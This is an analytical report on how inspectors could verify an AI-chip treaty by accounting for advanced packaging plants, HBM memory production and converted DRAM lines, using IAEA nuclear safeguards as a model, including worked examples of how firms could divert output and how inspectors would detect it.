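Most of the growth is at a few large campuses. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC will build three more packaging plants in the second phase of the Chiayi science park, which covers about 90 hectares. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC's Planned Chiayi Advanced Packaging Hub Clears Major Hurdle* gives 2031 as the completion date. Chen's *TSMC reveals dual purpose behind Chiayi AP7 plant as Yunlin expansion looms* reports that TSMC had planned six to eight phases at Chiayi and judged them insufficient. TrendForce reports that TSMC will probably build a packaging plant in Arizona on land it had set aside for a sixth logic fab, because it can't wait for a new site. Amkor's project nearby has grown from the $1.7 billion expected in NIST's summary of its subsidy to $7 billion.

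TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said in September that the company was building 25 logic fabs and packaging plants in 2026, compared with five or six in a normal year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

By 2028, Amkor, ASE, SPIL and Intel should all be packaging accelerators in volume, so packaging will probably no longer be a chokepoint in the sense of a step that one company controls. But the list of sites is still short enough to inspect. TSMC has gone from five packaging sites in Taiwan to seven while its CoWoS capacity was on course to rise about ninefold, so each site now accounts for much more output. An inspectorate could cover twenty or thirty sites, though keeping up with changes inside them would be harder.

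Announced schedules are a poor guide to those changes. The original plan for Chiayi had production starting by 2028, but Focus Taiwan says it started in June 2026. 赵's Wallstreetcn article, *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, gives the same start date but says TSMC was still installing machines and expected stable production only in 2027. Both could be true if one line was running while workers fitted out the next. An outsider can't tell, and the difference could be tens of thousands of wafers a month.

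A large packaging plant does not necessarily make AI chips. 赵 cites equipment suppliers who expect the first Chiayi plants to start mainly with a process for Apple's chips and add CoWoS later. A monitor who estimated accelerator output from Chiayi's floor area would have overestimated it at first, then underestimated it once TSMC changed the machines. A treaty should therefore require firms to declare each line and what it packages, and to update the declaration before converting a line.

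### Where a site begins and ends

A declaration also has to define the site, and a company may want to define it narrowly. SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs in China joined by a "wafer bridge", with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. For production, the two buildings are one continuous cleanroom.

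US export controls treated the two buildings as separate. One made advanced logic and was on the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The other could import many of the same machines because it was declared to run only older processes. A wafer could therefore start in the restricted building, cross the bridge for a step on a machine that could not legally be sold to the restricted building, and return.

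The article doesn't document any wafer making that trip, but suggests, based on the layout, that something does cross the bridge. A treaty inspector wouldn't need proof of a transfer, as an export-control official might, because the checkpoint count is unreliable if a track can carry wafers past it, even if no one has used the track yet.

The article gives other examples that don't involve a bridge. Pengjin, a start-up that was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic firm that was on it. Suppliers could also deliver machines to a warehouse, and the buyer could then move them into any fab. The article concludes that regulators should treat fabs in China as interchangeable.

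These examples are logic fabs, but packaging plants have the same problem, sometimes for innocent reasons. If TSMC builds its packaging plant on the Arizona campus, logic dies could go from fab to packaging without passing through a public gate. The campus's first two fabs already share one warehouse and one gowning building, where staff put on cleanroom clothing. TrendForce reports that TSMC may first try out CoPoS, a method that packages chips on square panels instead of round wafers, on a line at its subsidiary VisEra. A declaration that covered only plants TSMC owns directly would miss that line.

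The boundary should therefore follow how materials move. It should include every building that a bridge, tunnel, track or shared cleanroom connects to a packaging line, and the warehouses that serve the line, whoever owns them. Inspectors would also need the right to visit neighbouring buildings at short notice, because a company could otherwise put the important machines just outside the boundary. If a site is too large to enclose, as a campus of logic fabs and packaging plants may be, inspectors could draw a tighter boundary around the packaging cleanroom and count what crosses it. Someone would then also have to seal any bridge into the cleanroom or count what passes over it.

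### Counting what enters and leaves

With the boundary fixed, inspectors can keep accounts for each plant. The table sets out the steps and their cost in trade secrets.

| Step | What it can catch | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Declare lines and machines, then walk through the plant | Hidden rooms, links to other buildings, undeclared machines | Layout, choice of machines, spare capacity |
| Count logic dies, memory stacks and interposers entering | Purchases beyond what declared output requires | Customers' order volumes and launch dates |
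| Count packages and scrap leaving | Missing parts, false reports of failure | Yield |
| Watch the exits | Packages leaving off the books | Timing and destination of shipments |
| Sample and X-ray packages | Dummy scrap, accelerators labelled as something else | Package designs, including unreleased ones |

Suppose a plant packages Nvidia's Rubin, which has two compute dies and eight memory stacks. Over any period, the following should hold:

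compute dies received = 2 × (good packages + failed packages) + loose dies scrapped + increase in stock of dies

The same equation works for memory stacks, with 8 in place of 2, and for interposers, with 1. Dies can be counted, so the two sides of the equation should match exactly, and the plant should be able to explain any difference. Nuclear inspectors don't have this advantage, because they measure uranium and plutonium in powders and solutions, which always involves some measurement error.

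The easiest way to cheat is to under-report yield. If a plant receives parts for 105,000 packages and its true packaging yield is 97%, 101,850 packages work and 3,150 fail. If the company reports a yield of 95%, it declares 99,750 good packages and 5,250 failures. Those figures still account for every die, stack and interposer, but the plant has 2,100 undeclared working accelerators, enough to fill 29 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks.

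Inspectors can catch this only by looking at the scrap. The company has to show them 5,250 failed packages but has only 3,150, so the other 2,100 (40%) must be missing or fake. If the company has filled the gap with dummies that inspectors can recognise, checking six packages at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95). The company must therefore keep its scrap until inspectors have counted and sampled it, and inspectors should watch it being destroyed, because a failed package may still contain usable memory.

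Packaging yield is also among the figures a contractor would least want competitors to see, because it reveals costs. Customers could also use it to negotiate prices. The numbers of dies and stacks are sensitive because TSMC packages chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and each could use counts by product to work out how many chips the other was producing. The inspectorate could keep plant-level figures confidential and publish only national totals. That would keep company data from competitors and customers, but a government may still worry about inspectors from a rival state.

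Inspectors should count packages rather than wafers. TrendForce reports that CoPoS could raise the number of chips on each carrier from four to between nine and twelve. If inspectors kept counting carriers and assumed four chips on each, they would miss more than half of the plant's output.

Even an accurate material balance covers only the parts that inspectors saw arrive. If dies and memory stacks enter through an unwatched door and leave through it as finished packages, the declared accounts still balance. Inspectors could compare the plant's receipts with the logic fabs' shipments and with memory accounts that start at the wafer (covered in the next section), but they also need to control the plant's doors.

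### Watching the exits

Arms control offers a precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, an arrangement that lasted 13 years. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and the Americans could X-ray missile canisters leaving the plant.

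The inspections at Votkinsk worked partly because missiles are large, so inspectors could ignore a car or a worker with a bag. An accelerator package fits in a hand, and the 2,100 in the example above would fit in a van. Packaging plants' gates are also much busier. A plant that processes 40,000 wafers a month, with four to 26 packages on each, ships 160,000 to about a million packages a month. Finding an accelerator in an outgoing truck would not show a violation, so inspectors would have to match every tray with the records. They would also have to check people, rubbish and broken machines sent away for repair.

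The cleanroom makes this easier. To keep dust out, the plant holds the air inside at a higher pressure and passes people and materials through a small number of airlocks. Cameras and counters at the airlocks would cover far less traffic than at the outer gates. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach for data centres, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. In a packaging plant, the cameras could point at the airlocks and away from the machines, which would keep most process secrets out of view. Emergency exits and the openings used to move machines in and out would need seals.

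Seals are also the simplest check on the lines that a production limit would leave idle. Inspectors could seal the machines' power and gas connections and read the meters at each visit. Electricity use is very good evidence of whether a single machine that is supposed to be off has been running, though measuring a whole plant's use from outside provides little information.

Permanent monitoring is expensive. Twenty packaging sites would need 600 inspectors at 30 per site, as at Votkinsk. Cameras could replace many of them at cooperative companies' plants, but a state that suspected the host government of tampering with the cameras would want inspectors on site.

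### Sampling and X-rays

Inspectors also need to know what is in the packages they count. Server processors go through similar lines, so a company could label accelerators as server chips. The number of packages leaving the plant would still be correct, so the company would not have to hide any.

An X-ray image would expose most of this. Silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays but solder and copper are not, so a real memory stack shows up as a dense grid of connections and a blank piece of silicon doesn't. Inspectors could count the logic dies and memory stacks without opening the package. Chipmakers already use X-rays to look for bad joints. A sharper image would also reveal the wiring, which customers will want to keep secret. The two sides could limit the resolution to what the count requires, or have a sealed machine compare each image with a reference they have both approved and report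 only whether it matches.

The number of packages inspectors must sample depends on how little cheating they need to be able to detect. If 1% of the packages labelled as server processors are accelerators, inspectors need about 300 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 0.1%, they need about 3,000. At a large plant, X-raying every package as it leaves may be simpler, if the machine can keep pace with the production line.

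X-rays can't show whether a stack works. An X-ray of most H100s would show the disabled sixth stack, which could suggest 20% more memory than the chip can use. A plant could also pass off working accelerators as scrap, and X-rays wouldn't reveal it. Inspectors would have to power up some packages, including some rejects, on test equipment they trust.

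## Accounting for memory from wafer to accelerator

Inspectors at a packaging plant can count only the memory stacks that arrive there. To detect stacks sent elsewhere, they need to account for the memory maker's dies from the wafer through testing, stacking and shipping. The accounting must be accurate enough to reveal the smallest amount of missing memory that would matter.

### Setting a detection goal

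A detection goal sets the smallest undeclared quantity that inspectors must be able to catch and how soon they must catch it. Negotiators could derive the goal for memory from the size of the AI training run that an agreement aims to prevent. Analysts measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. This section uses 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a strict limit and 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a loose one. A later section covers the limits in actual proposals.

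Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one H100 does this much in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The smaller run would therefore need about 290 H100s and the larger one about 290,000. Each H100 has five stacks, each with eight DRAM dies and 16 GB according to Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*. The detection goals are therefore roughly 1,500 stacks for the smaller run and 1.5 million for the larger.

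The number of stacks needed depends on the accelerator. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a close relative of the H100, from Nvidia's Grace Hopper, with six 16 GB stacks. Nvidia's newer accelerators do more computing per stack. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators of 2026 to equal 23 million H100s. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is about two stacks per H100-equivalent. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four stacks and half the speed of an H100, so matching one H100 takes about eight stacks. The larger run would take about 600,000 stacks on Nvidia's current accelerators and 2.3 million on Huawei's.

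Inspectors should use the lowest figure for any accelerator that the state could get made. A longer run lowers that figure further, because a year-long run needs only about a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run.

Nuclear inspectors already have a goal of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which the IAEA estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

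Memory also needs less time to become part of a working accelerator as it moves through production. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. Packaging happens about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so someone who diverts a finished stack could have a working accelerator about two months later. Inspectors could reasonably check wafer accounts every quarter, but they would need to check finished stacks at least monthly.

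### From wafers to stacks

The number of stacks a factory can make follows from the number of wafers it starts:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

CXMT is a good worked example because outsiders know little about its yields. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect it to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, out of about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month in total. For HBM3 with eight DRAM dies per stack, they model a die yield of about 35% and a stacking yield of about 70%. At those yields, about a quarter of the DRAM dies that CXMT makes for HBM would end up in working stacks.

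The number of dies per wafer is an assumption here: 550, which corresponds to a die of about 115 square millimetres. A die as large as the base of an HBM4 stack would fit only about 450 times. With 550, the result is:

30,000 × 550 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ 8 ≈ 505,000 stacks a month

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei allow a rough check of the figure of 550 dies per wafer. In 2026, CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, should supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. If packaging yield is 80% and a quarter of CXMT's output goes to other chip designers, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks that year. Epoch AI also says that allowing for CXMT's gradual expansion and for production time cuts the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without those allowances, CXMT would make about 470,000 stacks a month, close to the 505,000 calculated from 550 dies per wafer. If Epoch AI used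 the same yields, its figures imply about 510 dies per wafer, so 550 is probably close.

Suppose the die yield is really 40%. The same wafers would produce about 577,000 stacks a month, 72,000 more than inspectors expect. Five percentage points is a small error for an outsider's estimate. Wang and colleagues put the mature yield for ordinary DRAM made with comparable technology at 85% to 90%, so CXMT has a lot of room to improve. Its yield could change by five points within months.

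The table shows how long a hidden five-point difference would take to add up to each detection goal. It uses the HBM wafer starts that Wang and colleagues expect at the end of each year and assumes constant yields.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Stacks a month at 35% die yield | Extra stacks a month at 40% | Time to reach 1,500 stacks | Time to reach 1.5 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
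| 2025 | 5,000 | 84,000 | 12,000 | 4 days | 10 years |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 505,000 | 72,000 | 15 hours | 21 months |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 926,000 | 132,000 | 8 hours | 11 months |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1,684,000 | 241,000 | 5 hours | 6 months |

An estimate based on wafers and yield is too imprecise for the smaller goal. To catch 1,500 missing stacks in a month at the 2026 rate, inspectors would have to know the die yield to within a tenth of a percentage point. The larger goal is more realistic. To divert 1.5 million stacks, CXMT would have to understate its yield by nearly nine percentage points for a whole year, and inspectors inside the factory ought to notice that.

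A factory could hide undeclared production more easily while a new line's yield is rising than by understating its yield by a constant amount. If the true die yield doubled to 70% while the declared figure stayed at 35%, the factory would make one undeclared stack for every declared one and pass 1.5 million in three months. Inspectors should therefore be suspicious if the declared yield on a new product stays flat for too long.

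### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

The IAEA divides each nuclear plant into accounting areas and periodically compares the books with the actual stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

When material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical inventories should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In bulk plants, which handle powders and solutions, inspectors check whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

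The IAEA expresses the measurement error it expects at each type of plant as a standard deviation, which ranges from 0.2% of the material at an enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If a separation plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of catching a real loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 26 kilograms. Someone could take less than that and hide it in the measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into "material unaccounted for".

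By the same arithmetic, at an output of 505,000 stacks a month, detecting 1,500 missing stacks in a month requires the memory account's error to have a standard deviation of about 0.09% of output, which is better than the IAEA expects of any bulk plant. Detecting 1.5 million missing stacks in a year requires only about 7.5%. However, the five-point difference in yield is 14% of output. If that were the typical error in an outsider's estimate, inspectors relying on such estimates would miss both goals.

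### Where the comparison fails

A memory maker knows its own yield, because every wafer has a known number of dies and the maker tests them all. In a plutonium plant, by contrast, some material clings to pipes and filters, so even an honest operator doesn't know exactly how much there is. In memory production, only the inspectors are uncertain, and with enough access they could remove most of that uncertainty.

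Whether a die works is harder to verify than how much plutonium is in a can. An inspector can weigh the can and measure its radiation with independent instruments, but the maker tests the die on its own machine and sets the pass mark. Wang and colleagues expect lower yields from HBM dies than from ordinary ones, partly because HBM dies have to meet stricter requirements. Some rejected dies may therefore work well at a lower speed. A state willing to accept slower memory could find some use for them, so inspectors can't assume that failed dies are harmless.

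Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors therefore have no similar way to detect that a die has left a factory. But Baker also notes that chip production is much more concentrated than the nuclear industry, so there are fewer places to watch.

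The physics of the bomb also keeps the IAEA's significant quantities fairly stable, whereas a goal measured in memory stacks has to fall as accelerators do more with each stack. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips still works when the quantity that matters shrinks, because inspectors follow each chip individually. This is true of finished stacks, but before stacking, any error in the yield stays the same size and so grows relative to the goal as the goal falls.

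Baker found no known case in which a state attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to take safeguarded material but never did, and the serious failures involved sites that inspectors didn't know about. Undetected diversions wouldn't appear in this record, but it suggests that good accounting pushes cheating elsewhere. For memory, the obvious place to cheat would be an ordinary DRAM line, which the next section covers.

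### Checks before stacking

The account needs two areas, one for making and testing dies and one for stacking them. Memory makers will object to inspectors watching either process closely. The IAEA lets a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying what happens inside. The same arrangement would suit stacking. For eight-die stacks, the two balances are:

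dies on finished wafers = dies passed + dies rejected

dies passed = 8 × stacks started + loose dies scrapped + increase in stock of dies

Chipmakers mark wafers with identity numbers and log their path through the machines. Inspectors would need the log of every HBM wafer, including those that broke or that the factory abandoned halfway. To check that the logs are complete, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, and comparing the logs with the factory's purchases of materials.

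Inspectors would also have to compare each stack with the wafers it came from, not with the wafers started that month. If CXMT goes from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month over a year, its monthly output grows by about 2,100 wafers each month. Getting the production time wrong by one month would change the expected output by about 35,000 stacks, enough for a serious false accusation. A fab also can't stop for stocktaking, so some wafers will always be inside machines. The IAEA handles this at large plants by having operators share detailed inventories almost in real time, with estimates for whatever is inside the equipment.

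**Test records.** The test machine produces a map of the good and bad dies on each wafer. Inspectors could check these maps by retesting randomly chosen finished wafers on equipment they trust. Retesting about 8,700 dies would give the yield to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Sixteen wafers hold that many dies, but defects cluster, so the sample should come from many more wafers. One point of yield is about 14,000 stacks a month at the 2026 rate, or 173,000 a year, which is precise enough for the larger goal. To reach a tenth of a point, inspectors would have to retest about 870,000 dies a month, 5% of the total.

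The records are useful even if the maker falsifies some of them, because a detailed lie is harder to keep consistent. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. A memory maker that lied about its yield would have to produce thousands of false wafer maps that matched its machine logs, repair records and the dies in its scrap bins.

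Scrap is probably the best evidence that a maker has declared a false yield, as it is at a packaging plant. If the maker declares a die yield of 35% when the real figure is 40%, about 825,000 of the 10.7 million rejects it declares each month, nearly 8%, must be missing or fake. Checking 38 of the declared rejects at random gives a 95% chance of finding a recognisable fake.

Scrap sampling can meet even the smaller goal of 1,500 working stacks. At a 70% stacking yield, that many stacks require about 17,000 good dies, equal to 0.16% of the declared rejects. Inspectors would need to check only about 1,900 rejects a month, compared with 870,000 dies to measure the yield accurately enough. Scrap sampling needs fewer checks because a single fake reject is itself evidence of a violation, while a yield estimate always has statistical noise.

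This works only if inspectors can account for every reject. The maker cuts thinned wafers on a sticky film and picks off the good dies, which leaves the rejects in place. A photograph of each used film would show how many dies the maker had removed, but breakage would complicate the count. Epoch AI says that wafers are thinned to around 50 micrometres for stacking, and silicon that thin cracks easily. If 1% of the rejects ended up as fragments, the maker could blame breakage for the loss of 107,000 dies a month, six times as many as the smaller goal requires.

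Inspectors should therefore count whole rejects and weigh the fragments. At 50 micrometres thick, a die of 115 square millimetres weighs about 13 milligrams, so 107,000 broken dies weigh about 1.4 kilograms. An error of one micrometre in the average thickness changes the estimated die count by 2%, or about 2,100 dies, which is fewer than 200 stacks. If inspectors weighed all 10.7 million rejects together, the same error would hide about 19,000 stacks. Inspectors would also have to examine some fragments under a microscope, since plain silicon weighs the same as memory.

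Nuclear scrap is much harder to measure. The IAEA expects an error of 4% for scrap stored separately and 25% for waste. In both the nuclear and chip industries, material recorded as worthless deserves more attention than its price suggests. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction of discarded AI chips, or that owners store them until they are obsolete. Observed destruction is the better option for memory dies, because those too slow for the newest accelerators may still be good enough for others.

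**Base dies.** Every stack has one base die, whatever its height. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes a stack of twelve DRAM dies and one base die. The number of base dies a factory uses therefore provides a separate count of the stacks it has started. If a factory declared stacks of twelve DRAM dies but built stacks of eight, its DRAM use would match its declaration even though a third of its stacks were undeclared, but it would have used more base dies than the declared number of stacks required.

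A stack's memory capacity wouldn't be enough to determine how many dies it contains. SK hynix reached 24 GB by stacking twelve 16-gigabit dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules*. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version of Huawei's 950DT gets 24 GB per stack from eight dies.

All these checks catch dies that disappear from declared wafers. A cheat who stole dies would still have to stack them to make HBM. Even a small theft therefore requires a hidden stacking line, whose machines may be easier to find than the dies.

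### Checks after stacking

Stacking also produces scrap. At a 70% yield, CXMT would produce about 217,000 failed stacks a month alongside 505,000 good ones. If 1,500 working stacks had been taken from the failed pile and replaced with recognisable dummies, inspectors would need to check about 430 items in the pile to detect the swap. They should also power up a sample of genuine rejects, as at a packaging plant.

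Once a stack passes its final test, yield no longer matters to the memory maker's account. The stack is a separate item that the maker can number and inspectors can count:

stacks passed = stacks shipped + stacks destroyed + increase in stock

The difference should be zero, as it should be for fuel assemblies. Inspectors can test this by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those stacks. If a warehouse should hold a month's output of 505,000 stacks and 1,500 are missing, inspectors who choose about 1,000 serial numbers have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing stack.

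The IAEA warns that a state may replace missing items with dummies or borrow real ones from another site during an inspection. An electrical test exposes the dummies. Serial numbers make borrowing harder, as would visiting a maker's warehouses simultaneously. A maker might also claim that the missing stacks had shipped the day before. Baker suggests a minimum holding period for AI chips to counter this excuse in data centres. Holding memory for a few days before shipping would counter it for makers.

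Inspectors then have to track each stack to the packaging plant. Scher and Thiergart propose chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer of a component and where they store it. Inspectors can check these records using the IAEA's method of transit matching, which compares every shipment reported by one site with the receipt reported by another. The IAEA sends states the results twice a year. That is too slow when a diverted stack could be in an accelerator within two months, but computers could match serial numbers daily. Any stack without a matching receipt after a week or two would need an explanation. Inspectors can also use makers' sales ledgers, which a later section covers, to judge whether the buyer was plausible.

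Even if the records match at the packaging plant, the stacks in packages that fail must still be accounted for. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, about 101,000 of 505,000 stacks a month would end up in failed packages, which is 67 times the smaller goal. The plant's scrap records should therefore list the serial number of every stack in a failed package.

Even stacks in good packages can return to the market. Wang and colleagues report, based on conversations with people in the industry, that some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules to China, where others can remove the HBM and repackage it with Chinese processors. If that is correct, a stack's record has to stay open until inspectors have seen the accelerator installed in a declared data centre or watched the stack being destroyed.

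## Detecting ordinary DRAM lines converted to HBM

Wafer and stack accounts cover only wafers that a maker declares as HBM. If a state took wafers from a line that officially makes memory for phones and laptops, the HBM accounts would still balance. To catch this, inspectors would have to recognise HBM production in a factory where nobody has declared any.

### What the two products share

The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). Samsung is converting lines at its P4 plant in Pyeongtaek to 1c, its newest DRAM process, and aims for more than 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki (2026). The process will serve both HBM and advanced ordinary DRAM, so an outside observer of the conversion couldn't tell how many of the wafers would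 become HBM.

The clearest difference on the wafer is that HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies of the same capacity, because their through-silicon vias (TSVs) take up space. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* lists densities of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, and 0.16 for its HBM3. At those densities, a 16-gigabit die measures about 54 square millimetres as DDR4 and 100 as HBM3. HBM4 dies are larger still because they have twice as many data connections, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025).

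HBM also needs the TSV, thinning, stacking and testing steps described earlier.

### Converting a line

A fab converts an ordinary DRAM line to HBM by starting fewer ordinary wafers and using the masks for an HBM die instead. Most of its machines stay in place, but it also needs machines to etch, line, fill and polish the through-silicon vias (TSVs). SemiAnalysis calls this equipment the main bottleneck in converting DRAM capacity to HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its ordinary lines, though they considered the conversion inevitable.

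The grinders, bonders and testers for the remaining steps can be in another building or belong to another company. *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Samsung is reusing equipment there that used to package Exynos phone processors. TrendForce reports that Micron is converting part of a fab in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line. In China, Patel and colleagues found that the packaging contractors JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for both stacking and TSVs. A DRAM fab there could therefore contribute to HBM production without owning any TSV machines.

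No maker appears to have published a conversion schedule, but available figures allow a rough one. TechPowerUp (2024) reports a TrendForce estimate that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. Epoch AI assumes a shorter time, five months from wafer to accelerator. The table also assumes that TSV machines take seven to nine months to arrive, the same as packaging equipment.

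| Starting point | What the maker still has to do | Time to first stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fab with spare TSV and stacking capacity | Change masks and start wafers | Just over six months |
| Fab with floor space but no TSV machines | Order and install machines, then start wafers | About a year |
| No free cleanroom | Build a fab first | About three years |

A maker in the middle row could save some time by starting wafers before all the machines arrive. The last row is based on Micron's second fab in Idaho. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron said construction would begin in 2026 and the fab would be operating by the end of 2028. Buying a building is quicker, and TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026) reports that Micron has been acquiring existing facilities.

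Inexperience can slow a first conversion much more than these times suggest. In March 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported a forecast that Micron would have capacity for only about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, half of what the industry had expected. It attributed the shortfall mainly to Micron's lack of experience with TSVs. Samsung and SK hynix were each expected to have capacity for at least 120,000. Two years later, Micron was increasing HBM4 shipments about twice as fast as it had increased those of twelve-die HBM3E, according to S&P Global (2026). CXMT is still at the earlier stage, and Wang and colleagues think it is struggling to make even eight-die HBM3 reliably.

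A treaty that limited HBM production would leave experienced makers with idle TSV machines, which would put them in the table's first row. Sealing those machines would therefore give inspectors several months of warning.

### Why HBM yields a third of the bits

In December 2025 Micron put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at three to one, meaning that a bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5. By May 2026 its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, was saying more than three. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) also uses a factor of three. Most of the ratio comes from die size and yield:

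wafers per bit of HBM, relative to ordinary DRAM = relative die area ÷ relative yield

TrendForce estimated in 2024 that an HBM die is 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and that its yield, including the TSV steps, is 20% to 30% lower. At the midpoints of those ranges, HBM needs about 1.9 times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity (1.4 ÷ 0.75). SK hynix's densities imply that the HBM die is 1.85 times as large, which raises the ratio to about 2.5 (1.85 ÷ 0.75). Base dies account for some of the remaining difference where the maker also cuts them from DRAM wafers. Newer generations are also harder to make. TrendForce reports that TSV yield becomes a critical bottleneck at twelve or sixteen layers, and Micron expects the ratio to keep rising.

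If an honest maker moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, its total bit output falls by nearly 7%. SK hynix similarly told investors in October that more fabs don't necessarily mean more supply as HBM's share grows, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. If the maker hides the HBM, its declared output falls by the full 10%.

This helps inspectors, because every gigabyte of secret HBM removes at least three gigabytes of ordinary memory from the accounts. A maker with poor yields loses more. At the yields that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT, about 25% of its HBM dies end up in working stacks. If 80% of its ordinary dies work and its densities match SK hynix's, the ratio is about six to one:

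1.85 × 0.80 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 6.0

If a DRAM line were secretly converted to HBM, the drop in ordinary DRAM output would show up 1.5 to 2 months before the first HBM stacks were finished, because ordinary DRAM takes that much less time to make.

### Diverting 2% of a large maker's wafers

Suppose a maker starts 350,000 DRAM wafers a month, as CXMT should by the end of 2026, and secretly uses 2% of them for HBM. With the same assumptions about dies per wafer and yields as in the preceding section, those 7,000 wafers produce:

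7,000 × 550 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ 8 ≈ 118,000 stacks a month

That is enough for about 14,700 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 11,800 if 20% of packages fail. The diversion would reach the looser detection goal of 1.5 million stacks in about 13 months, and the strict goal of 1,500 in about nine hours of production.

A more experienced maker would reach 1.5 million stacks sooner. TrendForce's figures imply that about 65% of an experienced maker's HBM dies end up in working stacks. At that rate, the same 7,000 wafers a month would produce about 313,000 stacks, and the total would pass 1.5 million in under five months.

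To produce only 1,500 stacks in a month, CXMT would need to divert about 89 wafers, or 0.025% of its total.

### Whether the missing DRAM would show in market data

At SK hynix's DDR4 density and an 80% yield, 7,000 wafers would otherwise have produced about 13 million gigabytes of ordinary memory a month, enough for 800,000 PCs with 16 GB each. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, so 2% of its output is only about 0.2% of world supply. They expect total supply in 2026 to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage.

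Prices wouldn't reveal such a small loss either. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data cited in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026). Long-term contracts now also cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, according to 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026), so average prices respond less to changes in supply.

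Analysts who follow one company closely would have a better chance of detecting a diversion, but CXMT is growing too quickly for this to work. Wang and colleagues expect its monthly capacity to grow by 85,000 wafers in 2026, or about 7,000 each month. A 2% diversion would look the same as a one-month delay in that expansion.

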